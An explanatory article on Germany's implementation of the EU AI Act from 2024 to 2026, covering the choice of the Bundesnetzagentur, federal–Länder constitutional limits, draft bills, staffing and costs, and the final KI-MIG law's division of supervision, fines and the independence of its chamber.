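# Germany's implementation of the EU AI Act under Volker Wissing and Karsten Wildberger, 2024 to 2026

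## What the AI Act required of Germany, and the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur (2024)

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, without being copied into national law, but Germany had to decide by 2 August 2025 who would enforce it. The German law that settled this, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. Two governments worked on it. Volker Wissing was minister for digital affairs and transport in Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the liberal FDP. Karsten Wildberger has led a new digital ministry since May 2025. The most important decision, to choose the Bundesnetzagentur (the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, post, energy and rail), dates from 2024.

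### The rules and their original dates

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and the use of systems that manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses. It also bans the police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other bodily features, though member states may allow limited exceptions.

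High-risk AI systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are listed in Annex III because they are used in certain areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring and work, essential services, policing, migration, justice and elections. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, supply instructions and put it through a conformity assessment before sale. The legal scholars Martini and Botta (2024) point out in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, that no state inspectorate tests every system in advance. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Much therefore depends on the public bodies that check systems already on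 the market.

Lighter transparency duties include making sure that chatbot users can tell they are dealing with a machine, and labelling deepfakes. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so the national authorities mainly supervise AI systems.

The original timetable, parts of which the EU later postponed, was staggered:

| Date | What was to apply |
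|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties; most other rules |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I |

### What Article 70 demands

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the outside organisations that may assess AI systems. The market surveillance authority receives reports of serious incidents, investigates, and can impose fines or order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. One body may do both jobs. A market surveillance authority must also serve as the single contact point for the public and other states.

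The authorities need enough money, technology and staff, and the staff must between them understand AI, data, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. Martini and Botta give the example of one office that may have to examine both a health app and an algorithm that selects job applicants. *Die europäische KI Verordnung*, a set of slides by the economics and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ), lists further tasks for Germany: rules on penalties, a database for AI in critical infrastructure and at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems.

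Article 70 also requires the authorities to act independently, and lawyers disagreed about how much independence that means. German federal agencies usually answer to a ministry, which can review their decisions and issue instructions. Martini and Botta hold that this has to stop for AI supervision, which would considerably reduce the number of candidates. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled several times that "independent" normally means free of any outside instruction, even where a law leaves out the word "completely". Martini and Botta grant that a looser reading is defensible, but a state that relied on it would risk infringement proceedings and then a costly reorganisation. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, took the looser view, telling the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024 that the AI Act requires less independence than data protection law does, according to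 the transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024).

### Who was in charge in Berlin

The economics ministry (BMWK) under Robert Habeck of the Greens and the justice ministry (BMJ) under Marco Buschmann of the FDP jointly led work on the implementation law, although Wissing was the digital minister. The two ministries had also led the negotiations in Brussels, under a decree Scholz issued on taking office in December 2021. Wissing's ministry, the BMDV, presented the government's agreed position when the EU's telecoms ministers met in the Council.

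This division of work appears in the Bundestag paper *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), the government's reply of 11 September 2024 to 30 questions from the CDU/CSU, then in opposition. The government planned to bring a bill to cabinet in the first quarter of 2025. It wanted a structure that was efficient, friendly to business and innovation, and careful with scarce resources. On 24 of the 30 questions, including which agency would do what, it said little more than that ministries were still discussing the matter.

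According to the answer, neither the draft budget for 2025 nor the medium-term financial plan included money for the new supervisors, because the plans were not far enough along to cost. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give these authorities adequate resources. At the Bundestag hearing four months earlier, Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, had told members that the authority would need a budget in the millions from the start. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI companies' association, had advised them to start hiring at once.

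### Three options

Germany could give the job to the data protection authorities, build a new agency, or enlarge the Bundesnetzagentur.

Germany's eighteen data protection authorities claimed sole supervision of AI and had the support of their European colleagues, according to heise online's *AI Act*. They are the federal commissioner (BfDI), one authority in each of the 16 federal states (Länder), and a second in Bavaria. Their best argument was that they were already completely independent, which was the hardest condition to meet, so no reform would have been necessary. Most AI systems process personal data, so these authorities would be involved anyway. The Act also makes them the first choice for supervising AI in policing, border control and justice, and it gives the European Data Protection Supervisor oversight of the EU's own institutions. France was extending its data protection authority's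 role in the same way.

Martini and Botta call the BfDI suitable for supervising AI, but they object because of how Germany divides up data protection. The BfDI supervises federal bodies and telecoms companies, while almost every other business answers to the commissioner of its own Land. If the BfDI took over AI, an ordinary company would answer to the BfDI for its AI system and to the Land commissioner for the data inside it, so the two fields would not be united as promised. They also see a conflict of interest between guarding one fundamental right and promoting innovation, which the AI Act also expects of its supervisors.

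Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, was blunter at the hearing. He wanted neither data protection nor consumer protection officials in charge because he feared a loss of competitiveness. Kilian reported founders' complaints that the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were more demanding than those in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. These complaints were secondhand and came from only one side, but the worry that one law would be interpreted in eighteen different ways was widespread. Fetic asked whether these offices had the skills to test products.

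A new agency would have avoided these drawbacks. Its powers could have been clearly separated from those of existing bodies, and it would have been independent from the start. Spain had set one up before the Act was final. Several people at the hearing liked the idea as a long-term goal, and Kilian and Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv both raised the possibility of a digital agency that would one day bring together the enforcement of several EU laws. But hardly anyone thought it feasible by August 2025. Fetic told the committee that a new authority would take time and energy that Germany did not have in the next twelve months, and Martini and Botta feared that it would be occupied with its own internal affairs just when companies needed answers. It would also have had to recruit scarce specialists without an existing organisation to offer them.

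That left the existing federal agencies. The candidates under discussion in Berlin included the BfDI, the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Cartel Office and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had openly asked for the task. Martini and Botta consider the Cartel Office and the BSI ineligible because they answer to ministries. On Roth-Isigkeit's reading of Article 70, answering to a ministry does not necessarily disqualify an agency.

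The Bundesnetzagentur already did similar work as both notifying authority and market surveillance authority for radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. It was also about to become Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which obliged Germany to free at least that part of the agency from ministerial control. Martini and Botta score the four candidates on five criteria. The Bundesnetzagentur gets a full yes for product safety and for notification, and a "partly" for complete independence, experience in promoting innovation, and work across sectors. The BfDI gets a full yes for independence and notification but a no for product safety. The two scores are close, and Martini and Botta favour the Bundesnetzagentur because data protection supervision is split and no single fundamental right defines the agency's mission. Their recommendation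 is conditional on Germany further strengthening the agency's independence, including its control over its own staffing.

Ehrig's support deserves some weight because she spoke for consumers, not industry. She thought the Bundesnetzagentur was the logical choice because it coordinated other authorities and handled complaints under the platform law. Fetic declined to choose. She considered the agency the more classic market surveillance body but thought it would have to hire people who understood fundamental rights. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association also declined to choose, even when an FDP member pressed her. She asked for one contact point and quick procedures, whichever body was chosen.

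### Why the constitution gets in the way

A single national authority is harder to create in Germany than in, say, Spain, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, leaves the execution of laws to the Länder unless it provides otherwise (Articles 30 and 83). This also holds for directly applicable EU law. Martini and Botta count up to 80 authorities that check product safety in Germany, most of them trade inspectorates of the Länder, and practice is uneven as a result.

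The federation can supervise private companies itself. Article 87(3) of the Basic Law lets it assign a task to a federal agency in any field where it has the power to legislate, including economic law. An ordinary statute is therefore enough to put AI companies under the Bundesnetzagentur.

The difficulty arises when a Land's police force or a town hall uses AI. Martini and Botta regard a Land's supervision of its own offices as part of what makes it a state. A federal agency could take over that supervision only through a treaty between the federation and the Länder or an amendment to the Basic Law. Otherwise, the Länder would have to supervise their own authorities. Roth-Isigkeit disagreed at the Bundestag hearing, arguing that the AI Act is product safety law aimed chiefly at providers of AI systems, so federal supervision of a product is not supervision of the office that uses it. But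 the Act also places duties directly on those who use high-risk systems, including public offices, and in those cases the supervisor does check the conduct of a Land authority.

The Basic Law also forbids, in principle, mixed administration, in which federal and Länder bodies run a task together and nobody can tell which of them is answerable for a decision. Roth-Isigkeit took the stricter view of this ban. He told the committee that the legislature could choose a federal agency or the Länder, but not a central federal AI office that works with sector authorities in the Länder. Kilian had just recommended something close to that, a federal task force to keep the Länder authorities to one interpretation. Martini and Botta are slightly more permissive. They accept coordination behind the scenes, but not a joint body that issues decisions to companies or citizens. In its September reply to the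 CDU/CSU, the government promised to respect the ban but did not explain how.

### Wissing's preference and the September principles

Wissing had decided early. In May 2024, the journalist Falk Steiner asked him who the German AI supervisor would be, and he replied, "The Federal Network Agency" (Bundesnetzagentur). The interview, *Volker Wissing*, was for the computing magazine c't and also appeared on heise online. In it, Wissing compared AI with the banking crisis, when financial markets had outpaced their supervisors. He argued that the state should understand the technology, oversee it and set up a certification system, but should not slow developers down, because they would go elsewhere.

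While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Wissing warned at a government digital summit in Jena against making Europe "the most strictly regulated market", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*. Once the Act was in force, he told the German Press Agency: "I would have wished for a more innovation-friendly regulation." In the same interview, reported in Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, he added that a compromise was better than no rules. He said that start-ups did not want to spend their money on lawyers, and that supervision should be lean and build on structures companies already knew. At the next digital summit, in Frankfurt on 21 October 2024, he promised a "wirtschaftsfreundliche Umsetzung" (business-friendly implementation), according to the FDP's *Deutschland zum KI-Land machen* (2024). He also announced AI centres across the country where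 smaller companies could test applications and get help with legal questions.

By then the government had chosen the authority he wanted. In September 2024 the BMWK announced in a LinkedIn post that the government had agreed on how to divide the supervision of AI, but gave no details. Heise online's *AI regulation* reported them after the ministry supplied them on request. Under these "basic principles", agreed by the BMWK and the BMJ, the Bundesnetzagentur would be the central authority and a centre of AI expertise, and would host the regulatory sandboxes. Existing authorities would supervise AI in their own fields: the Federal Motor Transport Authority for vehicles, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices for medical technology, and the financial regulator BaFin for banks and insurers. The Bundesnetzagentur would cover areas with no clear supervisor. The government hoped this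 would avoid duplicate structures and link AI supervision to the other EU digital laws for which the agency was responsible.

This was close to what Martini and Botta had recommended, though it left more to the specialist authorities. The BMWK's spokesperson named law enforcement, migration and justice among the areas that the Act newly brought under market surveillance, but the Act's wording favoured the data protection authorities in those fields. It was still open how the Bundesnetzagentur would work with those authorities and how many staff it would get. It was also unclear how far the federal government had agreed the plan with the Länder, whose digital ministers intended to discuss it at their next conference.

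## The first draft, the collapse of the government and the new ministry's bill (November 2024 to February 2026)

About two weeks after Wissing promised in Frankfurt to implement the act in a business-friendly way, the government collapsed. On 6 November 2024, Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner, after a long dispute over the budget. The FDP withdrew from the coalition, but Wissing left the party and stayed in office. The next day he also took over the justice ministry from Buschmann. The justice ministry and Habeck's economics ministry led the work on the AI law, so Wissing now shared responsibility for it with Habeck.

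Wissing could do little to advance the AI bill. The Social Democrats and Greens had no majority in the Bundestag, Scholz lost a confidence vote on 16 December, and the parties agreed to hold an election on 23 February 2025. The bill was due in cabinet in the first quarter of 2025, during the campaign and the coalition talks that followed. Bills lapse if the Bundestag does not pass them before its term ends, so even a cabinet decision in January would probably have achieved nothing. The Bundestag had not passed a budget for 2025 either.

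### The draft of January 2025

Officials in the two ministries nevertheless had a draft. The policy newsletter Tagesspiegel Background reported on it on 13 January 2025, and two weeks later the law firm SKW Schwarz explained it to clients in *Market surveillance and AI* (2025). The draft, BMWK and BMJ's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, contained a new AI market surveillance act, abbreviated KIMÜG.

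The first draft already contained most of the later law's structure. In line with the principles of September 2024, it made the Bundesnetzagentur both market surveillance authority and notifying authority wherever the act did not name another body. Authorities that already checked products such as machinery or medical devices would also check the AI in them. For policing, migration, justice and elections, the draft placed an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. Its members would be the agency's president and two vice-presidents, who would decide by majority and take no instructions.

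A coordination centre would provide expertise to other authorities on request, work towards a common interpretation of the law, inform small companies and help write technical standards. Anyone could complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about a breach of the AI Act, and the agency would forward the complaint if another authority was responsible. The agency would also run a regulatory sandbox, giving priority to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies.

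Funding was less settled. The two ministries planned to share the agency's extra costs "in the ratio x:y", and a note in square brackets said that figures for BaFin, the BSI, the Länder and the municipalities still had to be added before the bill went to cabinet. The draft never reached cabinet, and when the bans on prohibited practices took effect on 2 February 2025, three weeks before the election, no authority was in place to enforce them.

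### A new ministry and a missed deadline

Friedrich Merz of the CDU became chancellor on 6 May 2025, leading a coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats. He created the Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) and appointed Karsten Wildberger, who had run the electronics retailer Ceconomy, to lead it. The new ministry took over the AI Act, which ended the split in which two ministries wrote the law and a third represented Germany on digital matters. The ministry also began supervising part of the Bundesnetzagentur's work.

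Wildberger wanted the law to burden companies as little as possible. According to heise online, he told the press when the cabinet adopted the bill that it carried out the European rules "in a maximally innovation-friendly way". He said the government was "not building an additional bloated authority" and would rely on existing bodies and contacts. Wissing had said much the same in 2024. Wildberger's ministry put the aim into the law's title by replacing "ensuring conformity" with "promoting innovation", which changed the abbreviation from KIMÜG to KI-MIG.

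The ministry had not published a draft by the deadline of 2 August 2025. By then the bans had been binding for six months, and the AI Act's rules on fines had just taken effect. An employer who used AI to read the emotions of staff without a medical or safety reason was breaking the law, but until 29 July 2026 no German authority had the power to investigate or fine that employer under the AI Act. Data protection authorities could still act if such a system also broke data protection law. The duties for high-risk systems did not apply yet, so the lack of enforcement powers mainly affected the bans.

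Without the authorities, companies also had no official body to ask. Merz gave this and the threat of infringement proceedings as his reasons for haste in a letter to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026, printed at the front of the federal government's bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026). His wording suggests that the European Commission had not yet opened proceedings against Germany over the missing authorities, six months after the deadline.

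Heise online attributed the delay to the end of the coalition and the new elections. That explains the time up to May 2025, and perhaps the summer, but not the five months between the BMDS draft of 11 September 2025 and the cabinet decision of 11 February 2026, since the draft already had most of its final structure. The BMDS's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025) still left posts and costs blank, with a note that the ministries were negotiating them.

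### The autumn consultation

The ministry presented its draft on 12 September 2025, according to the law firm Heuking's client note *New draft bill for the implementation of the AI Regulation* (2025). Länder governments, associations and researchers commented over the following weeks. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute for the digital society, pointed out that Germany had already missed the deadline and welcomed the plan to pass the law quickly. Hamburg expected the proposed structure to bring efficiency, simpler administration and better coordination.

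Hessen was more critical. Its government objected that the draft did not name the authorities that protect fundamental rights, although data protection and anti-discrimination bodies had important expertise. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, these authorities can demand documentation on high-risk systems, and member states had to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024. Hessen also questioned the independence of the AI market surveillance chamber and warned that existing authorities would need more qualified staff because they would have to judge for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

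The Federation of German Industries (BDI) wanted to go further than the ministry. In its lobby register entry *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), it called for a new digital supervisor under Wildberger's ministry, a stronger Bundesnetzagentur and continued responsibility for the specialist authorities.

It is hard to tell how much of this changed the bill. The Bundesregierung states that it evaluated the submissions and that none decisively shaped the text. The cabinet bill does give Hessen part of what it wanted. It requires the Bundesnetzagentur to forward complaints that also concern a fundamental rights authority, and market surveillance authorities to exchange information with these authorities. But it still doesn't list them, and it did not move the chamber, whose location remained in dispute.

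The coordination centre gained the task of regularly involving civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the Länder. Companies can expect general guidance and training from the Bundesnetzagentur. Only public bodies can ask it whether a particular system counts as high-risk, and their ministries have to pay for the advice.

The government did not create the new authority the BDI wanted. It had considered a single body for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder, but rejected it mainly because the process could not be completed before the EU's deadline. That deadline had passed half a year before the cabinet adopted this reasoning. The government does plan to make the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for further EU digital laws, including the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products.

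### Three texts compared

| | January 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance where no other authority is named | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Notifying authority | Bundesnetzagentur, or existing product authorities | The same, but BSI for biometrics for the time being | Existing product authorities; BSI for biometrics for the time being |
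| Financial firms | Existing financial supervisors | BaFin, for high-risk systems | BaFin, for all AI systems directly tied to regulated financial business |
| AI used by Länder bodies | No exception | No exception | Authorities chosen by the Länder |
| Media | Powers of the Länder unaffected | No exception | Authorities chosen by the Länder, for journalism and advertising |
| Posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | 129 | Left blank | 43 |

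The cabinet bill's most important change to the division of powers is an exception that lets the Länder supervise AI used by their own public bodies, including those of municipalities. Neither ministerial draft had included such an exception in its list of responsible authorities. The federal government justifies it with the constitutional argument that Martini and Botta had made in 2024.

The January draft included a clause preserving the powers of the Länder over press and broadcasting, but the September draft dropped it. The cabinet bill restored the exception in a narrower form, for media companies that use AI in journalism or advertising. The government expects the Länder media authorities, which are independent of the state, to supervise this use. Deutsche Welle, the federal foreign broadcaster, keeps its own supervisory rules.

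The cabinet also added a rule for federal tax and customs authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to act if it believes that one of these authorities is breaking the AI Act in its tax work. If the two do not agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which also oversees the suspected authority.

BaFin's role grew with each version. The first draft referred only to the authorities that already supervised financial firms. The BMDS version named BaFin and listed 25 kinds of firm, from banks and insurers to crypto services, but limited its supervision to their high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The cabinet removed that limit, so BaFin now supervises every AI system directly connected with a bank's regulated business, whatever the risk category.

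The article in the cabinet bill no longer makes the Bundesnetzagentur the notifying authority where no other structure exists, although the bill's explanatory notes still give it that role. The BSI will approve the organisations that assess biometric systems until Germany names an authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For other products, the bodies that already approve assessors will continue to do so. The Bundesnetzagentur loses little in practice, because providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their products themselves.

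### Posts and costs

The first draft gave the Bundesnetzagentur 99.7 specialist posts and 29.3 support posts in areas such as IT and personnel. It would have added them in stages as the AI Act's duties took effect, with about 36 in 2025, another 67 in 2026 and the rest in 2027. The cabinet bill provides for 43 posts in total, with no later increase.

| Bundesnetzagentur | January 2025 draft (from 2027) | Cabinet bill (from 2026) |
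|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| Support posts | 29.3 | 9.8 |
| Pay, equipment and overheads per year | €17.0 million | €6.2 million |
| Other running costs per year | €1.4 million | €6.3 million |
| One-off costs | €2.0 million | €3.0 million |

The Bundesregierung does not explain the cut. It calls its estimate uncertain, because the law is broad and the market is growing fast, and says the numbers may have to change after an evaluation. Some details in the bill may help explain it. Running costs other than staff, which cover IT systems, the sandbox and outside experts, are more than four times as high as in the first draft. According to the explanatory notes, the coordination centre cannot do without such experts, because its own staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialisation in particular fields of AI. So the agency will buy in some of the work. The sandbox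 is also modest, offering companies regulatory guidance but no computing power or data.

Other federal agencies take on part of the work and get about 31 posts for it. The BSI gets 13, and a federal IT office for the security services gets 8 to advise on AI in policing and security. The occupational safety institute gets 5 to pass reports on unsafe systems to Brussels, and the federal data protection commissioner gets 4.6. Even if the first draft was meant to give the Bundesnetzagentur all of this work, which is unlikely, more than 50 posts would still be missing.

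The new total is exactly a third of the old one. This may be a coincidence, or a ceiling may have been agreed in the budget talks and then divided among the tasks. Wildberger had said he wanted a small agency, which would fit the second explanation, but no published document shows which is correct.

At 1,600 working hours per post a year, the cost tables assign about 18 of the 43 posts to market surveillance. Those 18 people would be responsible for most private uses of AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure across the country, and would also have to serve the chamber. Just under six people would handle complaints, and just under six more would approve and monitor tests of high-risk systems outside the sandbox. The coordination centre would have four people and the sandbox a little over three.

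The Länder will bear most of the cost. The government expects public authorities to spend €49.0 million a year on carrying out the law, €33.1 million of it by the Länder and €15.9 million by the federation. The largest item is the work of the Länder authorities that already inspect products and will now have to examine the AI in them. By the same conversion, this work amounts to about 170 full-time posts, more than nine times as many as the Bundesnetzagentur has for market surveillance. The figure is extrapolated from a survey of Länder that account for 76.5 per cent of such inspections. The Länder still have to find the money and staff.

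The Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that checks the cost estimates of federal bills, raised no formal objection. In its opinion, attached to the government's bill, it called the estimates especially uncertain and urged the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. It also recommended a review of how Germany divides market surveillance and data protection between the federation and the Länder, because it saw a risk of fragmented and duplicated supervision. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, raised a similar concern in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) on the day of the cabinet decision. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said the law would decide whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy, and pointed to the many federal, Länder and sector authorities already involved.

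## The law of July 2026: who supervises what, and what was disputed

Parliament dealt with the bill in less than four months. The Bundestag held a first debate on 20 March 2026, and on 23 March its digital committee questioned ten experts. One was Jonas Botta, who co-wrote the 2024 study on who should supervise AI. The heads of three agencies that had been candidates to supervise AI also came: Klaus Müller of the Bundesnetzagentur, Claudia Plattner of the BSI and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner. On 27 March the Bundesrat adopted a critical opinion. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains this opinion and a reply in which the government rejects most of the Bundesrat's proposals.

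The committee approved an amended bill on 10 June, with CDU/CSU and SPD in favour, AfD and Greens against, and the Left abstaining. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), gives each party's reasons. The CDU/CSU praised the use of existing authorities, and the SPD pointed to improvements in parliament. The AfD complained of new bureaucracy, with responsibility spread over six federal bodies and 16 in the Länder. The Greens found the supervisors too weak, too poorly resourced and not independent enough. The Left welcomed the overdue law but doubted that the chamber for policing and justice was independent.

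The Bundestag passed the bill the next evening. Its official minutes, Bundestag (2026), do not give the votes by party, but according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, the Left now joined the AfD and the Greens in voting against. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, a member of the management of the industry association Bitkom, welcomed the law, saying companies would have more legal certainty because they now knew who was responsible for what.

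On 10 July the Bundesrat considered a motion to call the mediation committee, in which the two chambers negotiate over disputed bills. Hamburg's government abstained (Hamburger Senat, 2026), which had the effect of a vote against because the Bundesrat needs a majority of all its votes. The motion failed, so the law could go ahead. The TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies, welcomed this in a statement in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) and called for the authorities to start work quickly. The law took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication.

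### Five cases

The federal government published the final text in the Federal Law Gazette. Under § 2, which authority supervises an AI system depends on who uses it and for what.

| AI system | Responsible authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm's hiring software | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(1) |
| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin | § 2(3) |
| Face recognition used by the federal police | AI market surveillance chamber | § 2(5) |
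| The same face recognition used by a Land's police | Authority chosen by the Land | § 2(6) |
| AI-generated images at a broadcaster | Media authority under Land law | § 2(8) |

The Bundesnetzagentur supervises hiring software because no inspectorate for such products existed before. If a Land ministry used the same software to hire staff, an authority of that Land would supervise it.

BaFin supervises a bank's credit scoring software because it has a "direct connection" with a regulated financial activity. The bank's hiring software has no such connection, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it. The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct", arguing that banks and supervisors would otherwise have to keep working out which authority was responsible for a system. The government refused because BaFin would then have to build expertise far outside financial supervision. It expected most cases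 to be clear and the rest to be settled quickly, but its examples were credit scoring and hiring, which are the easy cases. The Bundesrat had also asked about software for a bank's internal risk management, and the government did not say in its reply who would supervise that.

The choice of authority can also affect how quickly an order takes effect. A bank that challenges a BaFin order must still obey it while the challenge is pending. The law has no equivalent rule for orders on hiring software, so under general German administrative law a challenge normally suspends such an order unless the authority declares it immediately enforceable.

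When the federal police search recordings for a suspect's face, the chamber checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under § 4(5), it does not check whether the police had the necessary authorisation or whether the particular search was justified. Before a market surveillance authority acts against a public body, it must also give the ministry or office overseeing that body a chance to comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, unless the body is a law enforcement authority.

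Each Land decides who supervises its police under the AI Act. Article 74(8), which sets special conditions for supervisors in policing and justice, also applies to that choice.

The broadcaster's case turns on purpose. If a private broadcaster used AI to select job applicants, it would deal with the Bundesnetzagentur instead.

### Advice, complaints and tests

The coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur can advise these authorities and set up committees, but it cannot tell a Land authority what to decide. The government bases this limit on the constitutional ban on mixed administration.

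To get around the problem, the Bundesrat looked to a principle it called "Einer prüft für Alle" (one checks for all), under which authorities would recognise each other's assessments. It asked the government to have the centre study whether this could become binding. The government declined. It had not yet reached a final view on whether the Länder could transfer binding checks among themselves, which it said depended mainly on their own law.

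People with a complaint need not know which authority is responsible, because the Bundesnetzagentur tells them when it forwards their complaint. They can also go straight to another market surveillance authority, which must pass the complaint on or, if it keeps the case, send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy. The agency should therefore receive almost every complaint. The law sets no deadline for dealing with them. The Greens had asked for binding deadlines and for regular publication of patterns in the complaints, but the committee rejected both.

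The law gives universities, their spin-offs and research institutes the same priority in the regulatory sandbox as small companies and start-ups, if their projects meet the selection criteria and are close to practical use. Where a project touches on data protection, the responsible data protection authority takes part. The Bundesrat objected that developing, training and testing systems in the sandbox would be much harder without computing infrastructure. The government answered that it had calculated the necessary funds, and that Länder that wanted their own sandboxes would have to pay for them.

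Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside the sandbox, for example with customers or patients. They must first submit a plan to the responsible market surveillance authority. If they receive no answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved under § 14. This protects companies from delays by the authority, and the AI Act itself provides for approval by silence unless national law rules it out. But the Bundesnetzagentur has just under six posts for approving and monitoring such tests, so if many plans arrive at once, some tests could begin before anyone has read the plan.

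### Fines, and who is exempt from them

The AI Act itself sets the maximum fines. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for some breaches for which the AI Act sets no amount. These breaches include refusing an authority access to a system's records and failing to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights where the AI Act requires it. Once the duty to explain decisions under Article 86 applies, an employer can also face such a fine for not giving a rejected applicant an explanation they are entitled to. For a large employer, €50,000 is hardly a deterrent. An order to change the system or stop using it would matter more.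 To prepare one, the authorities can enter business premises during working hours, bring in outside technicians and examine software remotely through its programming interfaces.

The AI Act lets member states decide whether public bodies can be fined, and Germany exempted federal, Land and municipal bodies from both the national fines and the larger European ones. A supervisor that finds the police using a banned system can order them to stop but cannot fine them, which makes its independence from the government more important.

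### Is the chamber independent?

The final law kept the agency's president and two vice-presidents as the chamber's only members. For policing, migration, justice and elections, Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets member states appoint either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's rules on data protection in policing and criminal justice. These conditions include freedom from outside influence, a separate public budget and staff who answer only to the authority's members. The members may not hold another post incompatible with their duties.

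The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber met these conditions and asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, partly to avoid infringement proceedings. The government replied that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber satisfied the directive because it was completely independent, but it gave no further reasons.

Article 74(8) does not reserve the task for data protection authorities, so the dispute is about how independent the chamber is. The text of § 4 of the KI-MIG follows the directive closely. The chamber may not seek or accept instructions, and agency staff answer only to its members while working for it. But the chamber has no budget of its own and relies on the agency's money and staff. Its members also run the agency, which answers to ministries in other parts of its work. The Left considered this overlap a probable breach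 of the AI Act. A president who depends on a ministry's goodwill for the agency's budget may hesitate to order the federal police to switch off a system, even if nobody gives an instruction.

The Greens proposed housing the chamber in a separate independent unit, following the requirements of Germany's law on online platforms. This would have been a way to provide the greater independence that Martini and Botta had made a condition of their support for the Bundesnetzagentur in 2024. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the proposal down in committee, along with 20 other demands in the same motion.

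The government has the stronger argument that a body outside data protection may do the job. Its claim that this particular body is independent enough is much less certain, because the directive requires more than a ban on instructions. A court may eventually have to decide if the European Commission brings a case or a company contests one of the chamber's orders.

### One contact point or many

The government says it has created a "one-stop shop", meaning that a company, such as a manufacturer of medical devices, still deals with the authority it already knows. The Bundesrat wanted a single national authority as far as possible, and proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur also supervise AI in products such as machines and toys. It considered the principle of "one authority, one product" mistaken here because federal and Länder bodies would each have to build up the same scarce expertise.

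The government objected that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or toy that contains it. This is a strong argument for AI built into products. It also explains why the government rejected a request to have the Bundesnetzagentur enforce all the AI Act's bans, which would have given a manufacturer one supervisor for the bans and another for the rules on high-risk systems.

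The argument does not cover software that the Länder use in their own administration. The chamber and 16 Länder authorities could all assess the same face recognition system and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat warned that contradictory or late decisions could hamper the police. In its reply, the government acknowledged that risk and recommended close coordination, but said there were serious constitutional objections to a federal agency supervising Länder bodies.

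Tax software raises the same problem, because one Land develops a program and the tax offices of all the others use it. The Bundesrat proposed that a single assessment by the developing Land's supervisor should count in every Land. The government promised to examine the idea, but the final law does not contain it.

The Bundesrat also suggested letting individual Länder transfer their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. It cited a 4 December 2025 agreement between the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments that named the AI Act as a field where they could pool enforcement. The government said it would examine this as well, but the law again has no such clause. Yet on the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that the Länder may choose to delegate powers over AI systems to it. It did not explain how they could do so for their own offices without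 the treaty or constitutional amendment that Martini and Botta consider necessary.

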